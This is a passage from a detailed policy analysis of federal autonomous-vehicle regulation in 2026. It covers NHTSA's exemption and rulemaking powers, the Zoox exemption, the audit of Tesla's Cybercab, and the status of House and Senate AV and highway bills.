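| Safety standards | Write, amend and interpret them, including standards for driving software | A duty to finish one by a set date |
| Exemptions | Let a manufacturer deploy up to 2,500 noncompliant vehicles a year | A higher cap |
| Crash reports | Order companies to file them | A reporting duty that the agency can't revoke |
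| Defects | Investigate and force recalls | Federal approval of every model before sale |
| State law | Displace different state standards on an aspect of performance that a federal standard covers | New power to override other state rules |

NHTSA can therefore preempt some state rules. If it wrote a standard for how an AV responds to a stopped school bus, the 1966 Motor Vehicle Safety Act would stop California from imposing a different one on manufacturers. New York's licensed-driver requirement would probably survive, because it governs who must be in the car. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy in effect acknowledged this limit in a July 2026 letter to Congress. He asked for a voluntary pilot program "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws" and an end to "restrictive deployment caps", according to *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an analysis for the law firm Holland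 & Knight (Fischer, 2026).

NHTSA can also act against unsafe driving by automated vehicles without first setting a standard for how they should drive. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, a self-driving developer operating in Texas, after reviewing crash reports and video. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) says the crashes raised questions about how the software changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and partial obstructions. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after its vehicles drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

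### How a car without pedals gets permission

Federal law bars manufacturers from selling vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards unless NHTSA exempts them. One kind of exemption covers research and demonstrations, and companies that use it can't charge for rides. From 2016 through 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported AVs for 295 projects. It opened the program to American-built vehicles in 2025, and Amazon's Zoox received the first exemption for such vehicles that August.

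To charge passengers, Zoox needed a Part 555 exemption, a general exemption named after the regulation that governs it. A manufacturer can apply on several grounds, including financial hardship or the development of a new safety feature. Zoox argued that the standards prevented it from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA must agree and also find that the exemption serves the public interest. An exemption on this ground lasts up to two years, after which the company can reapply.

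NHTSA received Zoox's application on August 22, 2025. The company wanted relief from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, lights, rear visibility and windshield wipers. More than a hundred comments came in the following spring. Disability organizations and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the company, while labor groups were critical. NHTSA announced its approval on July 30, 2026, about 11 months after the application, and the exemption runs until July 31, 2028.

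The approval bars Zoox from selling the vehicles to the public and requires it to report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, according to Carrier Management (2026). In its notice, NHTSA (2026) also said it would issue "Operational Authorizations", which it may expand as the technology matures. This comes close to advance approval, which federal law doesn't otherwise require for cars. Waymo, which dominates the robotaxi market, needs no such authorization because its cars keep their manual controls and meet the existing standards.

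### What the cap means for a fleet

The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30113*, caps this kind of exemption at 2,500 vehicles a year. A newcomer such as Zoox could therefore deploy 5,000 over two years, more than the roughly 3,000 cars Waymo had in February 2026. Waymo's fleet provided 400,000 rides a week, or about 133 per car. At that rate, 5,000 vehicles would provide about 667,000 rides a week.

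The cap of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year would become a serious constraint later. If a robotaxi lasts five years, even a company that always renewed its exemption could keep only 12,500 on the road (5 × 2,500), because it would then need each year's allowance to replace old vehicles. The cap also makes mass production hard to justify, since a factory able to build 250,000 cars a year would use up the annual allowance in less than four days. The cap does not apply to AVs that keep the manual controls and meet every standard.

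The reported House plan to raise the cap to 90,000 is not part of the SELF DRIVE Act. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* attributes it to a separate draft from Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The article is a weak source for the figure because it also says exemptions now last one year, when Zoox's lasts two. PolicySoup's *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says H.R. 7389, the broader vehicle safety bill, has "higher eligibility thresholds" but gives no number. Covington's June summary of that bill mentions no new cap. It does mention a one-year deadline for exemption decisions, which NHTSA already met in the Zoox case.

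The 90,000 figure is therefore best treated as an unconfirmed proposal. If it were adopted with the five-year term that AlgeriaTech also reports, one manufacturer could deploy 450,000 noncompliant vehicles before it had to reapply, compared with 5,000 now.

### Tesla's attempt to do without an exemption

Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a two-seater with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, already met the federal standards. The Cybercab began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The next day NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 Cybercabs, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). NHTSA said it would examine whether Tesla had relied on a judgment that some requirements did not apply to an automated vehicle.

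Tesla can reasonably argue that federal standards don't require a steering wheel. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told an interviewer in July that they don't and that they contain only "some indirect references" to one. The argument is weaker for pedals and mirrors. Zoox sought exemptions from the brake and rear-visibility standards, and NHTSA would have little reason to propose dropping the brake pedal requirement if it already didn't apply.

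Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, took the audit as a sign that NHTSA was "super frustrated with Tesla", according to *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (Axios, 2026) reported that Moravy had earlier said on an earnings call, "I feel like we have a partner there". If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, the cap won't limit the Cybercab. If it doesn't, Tesla may still be able to apply for an exemption for the cars it has built, because an interim final rule the agency announced in July gives its administrator discretion to cover vehicles manufactured before an exemption takes effect.

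### Which federal actions are binding

Duffy's April 2025 AV framework was meant to move the country "closer to a single national standard", according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*. The framework imposed no duties itself, but NHTSA soon used its existing powers to shorten its crash-reporting requirements and open the research exemption to domestic vehicles. Many later measures are still proposals.

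| Action | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AV framework, April 2025 | Policy statement | Not binding |
| Revised crash-reporting order, 2025 | Binding order | In force |
| Changes to standards on gear displays, windshields, tire labels and brakes, March to June 2026 | Proposed rules | Comment periods over; no final rules known |
| Reconsideration of steering wheels, July 2026 | Stated intention | No timetable |
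| Standards for driving behavior, July 2026 | Planned rule | At the earliest stage |
| Zoox exemption, July 2026 | Binding decision | In force until July 2028 |
| National AV strategy, September 2026 | Guidance | Not binding |
| Changes to the lighting standard, October 2026 | Proposed rule | Comments closed November 25 |

The proposed changes to existing standards would no longer require AVs without manual controls to have equipment that helps only a human driver, such as a display showing which gear the car is in or a windshield defroster. These AVs would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars. The brake standard tests whether a car can stop on command, and NHTSA treats the software's decision about when to brake as a separate question.

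Morrison said in July that NHTSA would "absolutely" consider ending steering wheel requirements, but Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reported that he gave no timing. The standards mention the wheel only indirectly, so NHTSA would probably have to amend scattered references to it. NHTSA is further along with its June proposal on brake pedals, having published the text and taken comments.

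The October lighting proposal includes specifications for cyan lights on AVs. Carter (2026) suggested in the Jalopnik article *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that the agency tailored the package to Tesla. Tesla would benefit, but so would other companies. Zoox's vehicle also has no steering wheel, and the company needed an exemption from the same lighting standard.

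NHTSA predicts in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that once it finishes updating the standards, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". The exemption cap would then no longer limit these vehicles, even if Congress did nothing. But NHTSA could also no longer impose the conditions it attaches to exemptions, including the operational authorizations it requires of Zoox. If it removes the equipment requirements before it has standards for driving behavior, it will have less control over new robotaxis without pedals than it has now.

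#### Rules on how AVs drive

The planned behavior rule is the closest the department has come to the national performance standard that critics of the House bill want. NHTSA intends to identify "behavioral competencies" for AVs and write tests to measure them. Morrison wants the tests to be objective, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle passes. He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

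The Office of Management and Budget lists the rule at the "prerule stage" with no legal deadline. The first formal step, an advance notice inviting comments, was due in October 2026, but NHTSA had apparently not published it by early December. The agency would then have to propose a rule, consider more comments and issue a final version. It is also paying for a $5 million research consortium to gather data for the standards. The three-year project began in July 2026 and would end in mid-2029, so NHTSA would have to finish the rule before the research ends or miss Morrison's target.

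The list classifies the rule as deregulatory, although it would presumably add requirements that no AV now has to meet. The label helps NHTSA because a 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one.

NHTSA has meanwhile relied on informal pressure. In a July 8 letter, it told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, and it called them to meetings about solutions. The agency threatened enforcement in the letter but set no standard. It is also rewriting its 2017 safety guidance, and the new version will be voluntary. In June the US delegation supported a United Nations technical regulation for automated driving, but the regulation won't bind American companies unless NHTSA adopts it through a rulemaking.

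#### The national strategy

DOT's *America Leads* (2026), the strategy Duffy released on September 3, covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, called it "a road map rather than a rulebook". The Trucker's *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built* criticized Duffy's news release for giving goals but no path to them. The strategy itself lists rulemakings, but the timing of many is uncertain.

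The strategy is more modest about state law than the department's other statements. Five weeks earlier, NHTSA had said its work would inform a single national standard "to eliminate the patchwork regulatory landscape". The strategy leaves licensing, registration and traffic enforcement with the states. It also describes federal work to put traffic rules into a machine-readable format, which would make it easier for software to follow different state laws and would not override any of them.

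### Agency rules or a statute

NHTSA can write these rules without a vote in Congress, but a later administration can change the policy. The Biden administration proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national program for AVs, in its final days. The Trump administration withdrew it on June 26, 2026, after companies indicated that few would join and safety advocates objected that a voluntary program was not comprehensive enough. Under President Biden, the federal truck regulator refused to exempt Aurora from warning-light rules, then granted a temporary waiver under President Trump.

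Those examples involve a proposal and a waiver, which officials can drop easily. Repealing a final rule is harder, because the agency must propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that can survive a lawsuit. A rule that NHTSA finishes just before January 2029 would be less secure, since the Congressional Review Act lets Congress repeal recent rules by a simple majority vote if the new president signs the repeal.

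Court challenges are another risk. An adverse ruling led NHTSA to change its test procedure for seat belt anchorages in 2024. Behavior standards may be easier to challenge, because the law requires an objective test and it is hard to write one for the right response to a confused pedestrian.

Rulemaking is also slow. NHTSA has had a broad project to adapt its standards to AVs since 2018, according to the National Law Review. Even removing obsolete text from its rules took about 13 months, from proposals in May 2025 to final rules in June 2026. At that pace, the windshield changes NHTSA proposed in March 2026 would become final around April 2027. Under the proposed schedule, they would apply to vehicles built 180 days or more after that.

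A statute would last longer and could settle questions that NHTSA can't, such as whether New York may require a driver. But H.R. 7390 would still leave NHTSA the slow work of writing the safety case standard. Congress could set a deadline, but NHTSA has missed many of those.

Statutes are also difficult to correct. If Congress wrote a detailed driving test into law and companies learned to pass it without driving more safely, NHTSA could not replace the test on its own. That is a good reason to leave the tests to the agency and use legislation to give it the powers and duties it lacks. The exemption cap, for example, was still 2,500 when Zoox applied, although the House had voted to raise it in 2017 and senators had tried again in 2021.

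## The bills in Congress after the hearing

Only Congress can raise the cap on exemptions or decide whether a state may require a driver. Members introduced or drafted several bills on automated vehicles in 2026, but none had become law by December 8. The SELF DRIVE Act passed a House subcommittee by one vote in February and apparently went no further. A different House committee approved rules for driverless trucks as part of a large highway bill, with only two votes against. The Senate Commerce Committee has apparently not voted on a framework for automated vehicles.

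### The House began before the Senate hearing

The House was already working on self-driving vehicle legislation when Cruz held his hearing. Sidley reported that Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in January, and the House text is dated January 5. On January 13, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on the draft and 15 other bills, and Brooks testified there.

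Latta introduced the finished bill, H.R. 7390, on February 5, the day after the Senate hearing. House members had already published most of the text and taken testimony on it, so the bill was probably not a response to the hearing. Both chambers also had reason to start early in the year because the highway law would expire in September.

### A 12–11 vote

On February 10, the subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send H.R. 7390 to the full committee. It was one of 12 bills on the agenda, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026). In 2017, the full committee approved the first SELF DRIVE Act 54 to 0.

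Democrats opposed the new bill even though Dingell had helped draft it. The U.S. House of Representatives record for the bill, which Latta introduced, lists 11 cosponsors, all Republicans, and Dingell is not among them. Lawmakers release discussion drafts to invite comments, and doing so does not commit them to the bill that follows.

Preemption was probably the biggest obstacle. Under H.R. 7390, states would lose some of their powers over a manufacturer as soon as it had written a safety case, even if NHTSA had not yet issued its rule on safety cases. Democrats who agreed with Cantwell that preemption required a law with "real teeth" had reason to oppose that timing. The Teamsters had also fought the House proposals in January, and many Democrats rely on union support.

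Other complaints were easier to fix. The Bilirakis substitute, dated two days before the vote, would have restored the provisions on crash reports and safety cases that the introduced bill had dropped. If Republicans were willing to concede those points, disagreement over them is unlikely to explain why the vote split so evenly.

### A vehicle safety bill without an AV framework

The full House Energy and Commerce Committee took up 16 bills on May 21. It approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, H.R. 7389, by 48 votes to 1, according to the committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act was not among the 16.

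Republicans have a majority on the committee, so its chairman, Brett Guthrie, could probably have won a party-line vote on the SELF DRIVE Act. But the committee was preparing its part of the highway bill, which would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and including a contested title on autonomous vehicles could have lost some of those votes. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little of Holland & Knight, 2026) reported that the committee had not reached a bipartisan consensus on the bill. The committee's leaders said they would keep trying to include it in the final highway package.

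H.R. 7389 is mainly about ordinary cars. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who used to reconstruct crashes as a police officer, praised its provisions on tires and its studies of flammability standards. He also mentioned the Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act, a separate bill in February that had since become part of H.R. 7389.

The bill's provisions on automation are modest. Besides its measures on consumer information and wheelchairs, it would require NHTSA to decide exemption requests within a year and review all its vehicle standards every four years to identify possible reforms, according to Covington. The reviews could help AV makers by identifying requirements that make sense only for human drivers, though NHTSA would still have to change each one by rulemaking.

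Peters and colleagues concluded that H.R. 7389 contained no major AV provisions. The 48–1 vote therefore shows that the parties could agree on vehicle safety, but not that they agreed on safety cases or state powers.

### Rules for driverless trucks

Two House committees share responsibility for automated vehicles. Energy and Commerce oversees vehicle design and NHTSA, while Transportation and Infrastructure oversees the operation of commercial trucks and buses, which the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulates. Transportation and Infrastructure could therefore write rules for driverless trucks without waiting for Energy and Commerce to settle its dispute over cars.

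The BUILD America 250 Act, H.R. 8870, a five-year, $580 billion bill to renew the highway programs, includes the framework for self-driving trucks. Sam Graves, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, released the text on May 17, and the committee approved it 62 to 2 on May 22. Only the committee had voted on the bill, although the title of the Holland & Knight article describes the truck framework as passed by the House. In statements published by House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats (2026), the committee's leaders from both parties looked forward to a vote by the full House.

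*Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* (Cannon, 2026) describes such rules as "a long-time goal of the autonomous trucking industry". In 2025, Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would let Level 4 and 5 trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard. The committee's framework has the same general purpose and, like Fong's bill, would allow warning beacons on the cab, but it also attaches many conditions.

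#### What the truck framework would require

The Department of Transportation (DOT) would have two years to write a national safety standard. Manufacturers would have to show, through a documented safety case, that an automated truck or bus is at least as safe as one with a human driver. H.R. 7390 requires only that a vehicle pose no "unreasonable risk" and lets each manufacturer decide what that means.

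The comparison with human drivers makes the truck standard more demanding as written, but that comparison would be hard to make for deaths. To show a death rate below the national average, trucks would have to drive 270 million miles without a death. Ten trucks each driving 500 miles a day would need 148 years to do that, and a thousand would need about a year and a half. These figures are only a guide because the death rate for trucks differs from the national average, but DOT would clearly have to accept other evidence from new companies, such as less serious crashes, track tests and simulations.

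The bill would require a person aboard in three cases:

- vehicles carrying hazardous materials that require warning placards
- vehicles carrying mainly children, such as school buses
- vehicles with a Level 3 system, which need someone in the driver's seat ready to take over.

Remote drivers and remote assistants who perform part of the driving would need the proper license for the truck. Both groups, and the dispatchers of driverless trucks, would have to work in the United States. This is close to what Senator Markey wanted from Waymo, but it would apply only to commercial vehicles and might not cover assistants who only give advice, as Aurora's do.

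Time spent monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time under the federal fatigue rules. Those rules generally let a truck driver drive for 11 hours before taking a 10-hour break, so a company would need at least three people to staff one monitoring post for 24 hours.

A new committee of members from labor, industry, law enforcement, insurance, research and safety groups would advise DOT on further rules. It would also consider how many trucks a remote worker can safely be responsible for. The San Francisco blackout, which overwhelmed Waymo's assistants, showed why that ratio matters. The bill would also put crash reporting for automated trucks into law and pay for training drivers and mechanics.

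According to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*, the version of the bill released in May would make the manufacturers of Level 4 and 5 trucks take on the driver's duties. This resembles Smith's principle that the company is the driver. Such a rule would matter even more in freight, where one company may build the driving system and another own the truck.

#### State law and driverless trucks

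Transport Topics said the proposal would replace varying state rules with national performance standards. The law firms describe a narrower bill. Covington says it would authorize the federal truck regulator to preempt certain state rules. Peters and colleagues say it would clarify that existing preemption of state truck safety laws also covers automated trucks.

Under existing law, DOT can review a state's truck safety rule and block the state from enforcing it. DOT can block a rule stricter than the federal one only if it finds that the rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. If the law firms are right, California could keep requiring a million test miles until DOT ruled against it. Farrah had asked for more, a guarantee from Congress.

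| | Truck framework in H.R. 8870 | H.R. 7390 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Automated trucks and buses in interstate commerce | Vehicles with Level 3 to 5 systems |
| Safety test | At least as safe as a human-driven vehicle | No unreasonable risk, by the manufacturer's own criteria |
| State law | Existing truck preemption, which depends on a DOT decision | A new clause that takes effect once a manufacturer has a safety case |
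| Deadline for the safety case rule | Two years | September 30, 2027 |
| Best committee result | 62–2 in full committee | 12–11 in subcommittee |

Cantwell had called the fear of large driverless trucks the crux of the dispute, yet the truck rules advanced much further than the car rules. Conditions such as job training, a place for labor on the advisory committee and limits on offshore staff address concerns that unions had raised, and they probably made the framework easier for Democrats to accept.

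The 62–2 vote doesn't show how much support driverless trucks have, because the truck rules were one subtitle of a bill that would also fund roads, bridges and transit in members' own districts for five years. Cruz hoped that putting AV legislation in a highway bill would help it in the Senate for the same reason.

H.R. 8870 contains little on passenger AVs beyond requiring studies of AV accessibility, cybersecurity and whether NHTSA's crash reporting is adequate. It would also stop DOT and recipients of federal funds from buying lidar sensors from "countries of concern".

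### The Senate drafts but does not vote

In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees both NHTSA and truck safety, so it could write a single bill for cars and trucks. Before the February hearing, United for Autonomy, a coalition that favors a federal framework, praised the committee for using the hearing to "kick off its process for drafting" AV legislation. The hearing may therefore have influenced the Senate's bill more than the House's, but the coalition was describing only what the committee planned.

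In June, Peters and colleagues wrote that the committee was reportedly working on a comprehensive bill covering both kinds of vehicle. They did not know how it would differ from the House proposals or when the committee would consider it. By early December, Cruz had apparently not released such a bill or brought one to a vote.

Individual senators had introduced narrower bills in 2025. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed making DOT update its vehicle standards for AVs, which would make it easier to sell new designs. Markey and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Stay in Your Lane Act, which would make manufacturers define the conditions in which their vehicles can drive safely and keep them within those conditions. Neither bill would settle how power is divided between the federal government and the states.

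On July 22 the committee approved a different vehicle bill, Bernie Moreno's ban on certain Chinese cars, which he said would prevent a "massive national security threat", according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). A crowded calendar therefore does not fully explain the lack of an AV vote.

The Senate's highway bill was also late. One reason was that several committees had to write parts of it, according to Shelley Moore Capito, the West Virginia Republican who chairs the Environment and Public Works Committee, and Sheldon Whitehouse, its senior Democrat (Roll Call, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). Even if Cruz had finished an AV title, it would have had to wait for the other committees to finish their parts.

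### Kevin Mullin's emergency response bill

On July 28, Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is just south of San Francisco, announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. The bill would set standard procedures for AV companies to follow when their vehicles come upon a fire, crash, road closure or other emergency, according to *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026). Maxwell called it a response to Waymo cars that had delayed emergency crews, worsened traffic jams and driven through construction zones.

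San Francisco's leaders supported the bill, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Traffic jams involving robotaxis on July 4, along with the cars' failures during the earlier power outage, had just increased public scrutiny of the cars, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

Mullin responded to these local complaints with a bill for a national standard. Most critics at the Senate hearing also wanted more federal regulation, and they objected to losing state protections before federal rules were in place. Under a national standard, firefighters in Phoenix or Atlanta could benefit from the same rules as those in San Francisco, and companies could train staff on a single procedure. California already has its own emergency rules, so Congress would have to decide whether a national rule would set a minimum or replace the state's.

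Mullin introduced the bill shortly before the August recess, in a Republican-controlled chamber. It has apparently not had a committee vote. NHTSA had already summoned developers to meetings on the same problem that month, which may have made a new law seem less urgent.

### How Congress met the September deadline

Cruz's plan depended on Congress passing a long-term highway bill in 2026. But Wilson (2026) wrote in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* that no Congress has ever renewed the programs on time. The 2021 infrastructure act became law more than a year after the previous act was originally due to expire.

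The schedule slipped again in July. Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that Graves's bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. Two weeks later, Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap* that Capito was planning to extend the existing programs to December 11 in a temporary spending bill. Congress was preparing to delay the highway bill when Duffy asked it that month for an AV pilot program with power to override state laws.

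The extension, H.R. 6500, passed the Senate 90 to 6 on August 8 and the House 370 to 48 on September 1, according to the American Public Transportation Association's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). President Trump signed it the next day. The association complained that the extension would cut federal transit investment by 20%.

Money was a major reason for the delay. Fuel taxes and the other charges that pay for the highway programs don't bring in enough to maintain them. Graves's bill would add an annual fee on electric vehicles, but Wilson reported that the Bipartisan Policy Center and others had warned the fee would fall far short of closing the gap. Congress put off deciding how to pay for the rest until after the midterm elections.

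AV policy seems to have played little part in this. Cruz was right that Congress must pass highway funding, but it could do so with a short extension that left out AV provisions and postponed the harder policy questions. A senator has much less leverage to attach a disputed proposal when colleagues can extend the old law for ten weeks instead.

### After the midterm elections

In November, Democrats won control of the Senate for the Congress that begins in January, according to News From The States' *What to watch* (2026). Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and former chair, would be the natural choice to lead it again. This would change the party balance on a national AV law less than it might seem, because most bills already needed 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Cruz could not have passed a framework without some Democrats. But the chair decides which bills come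 to a committee vote and usually writes the first draft. If Cantwell chose to pursue a framework, the draft would include her conditions from the start, among them a well-staffed NHTSA and limits on arbitration.

The change could also make Republicans more willing to compromise before January. A similar hope failed in 2018, and this time Congress had even less room for a deal. The Highland County Press' *Congress faces crammed lame-duck session with little bipartisan appetite* (2026) described an agenda that included a House vote on impeaching Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary.

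The full House had not voted on the BUILD America 250 Act by November 23, according to *The federal highway authority behind south valley road work lapses Dec. 11* (2026), an automated local news report from South Valley Ledger that cites Congress's records. The bill's supporters were still campaigning for it that month.

On December 8, three days before the extension ran out, the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced another temporary spending bill. News From The States reported that the Senate was considering one that would run to March 19 and might include provisions on farming, spying and the Iran war. The article did not mention AVs. The highway programs would also lapse on December 11 without another extension.

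| Measure | Last known step | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390 | Passed subcommittee 12–11, February 10 | Apparently no full committee vote |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, H.R. 7389 | Passed full committee 48–1, May 21 | Apparently no House floor vote |
| BUILD America 250 Act, H.R. 8870, with the truck framework | Passed full committee 62–2, May 22 | No House floor vote by November 23 |
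| Senate Commerce Committee's AV bill | Reportedly in drafting, June | Apparently not released |
| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | Unveiled July 28 | Apparently no committee vote |
| Highway program extension, H.R. 6500 | Senate 90–6, August 8; House 370–48, September 1 | Law, expiring December 11 |

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse. Members can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and must go through committee again. The 62–2 vote for the truck framework would carry no legal weight, although it would show the next committee that a bipartisan version is possible. H.R. 7390 would start again from a weaker position than its 2017 predecessor, which passed the House before it lapsed.

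The next highway deadline may be harder to postpone. The fund that pays for the programs could run out of money by the summer of 2027, according to Planetizen's *To extend surface transit funding, senate leader suggests government bailout* (2026). Another short extension would keep the programs authorized but would not refill the fund, so Congress would have to find new money. It could transfer money from general revenue and postpone the long-term bill, including any AV provisions, again.
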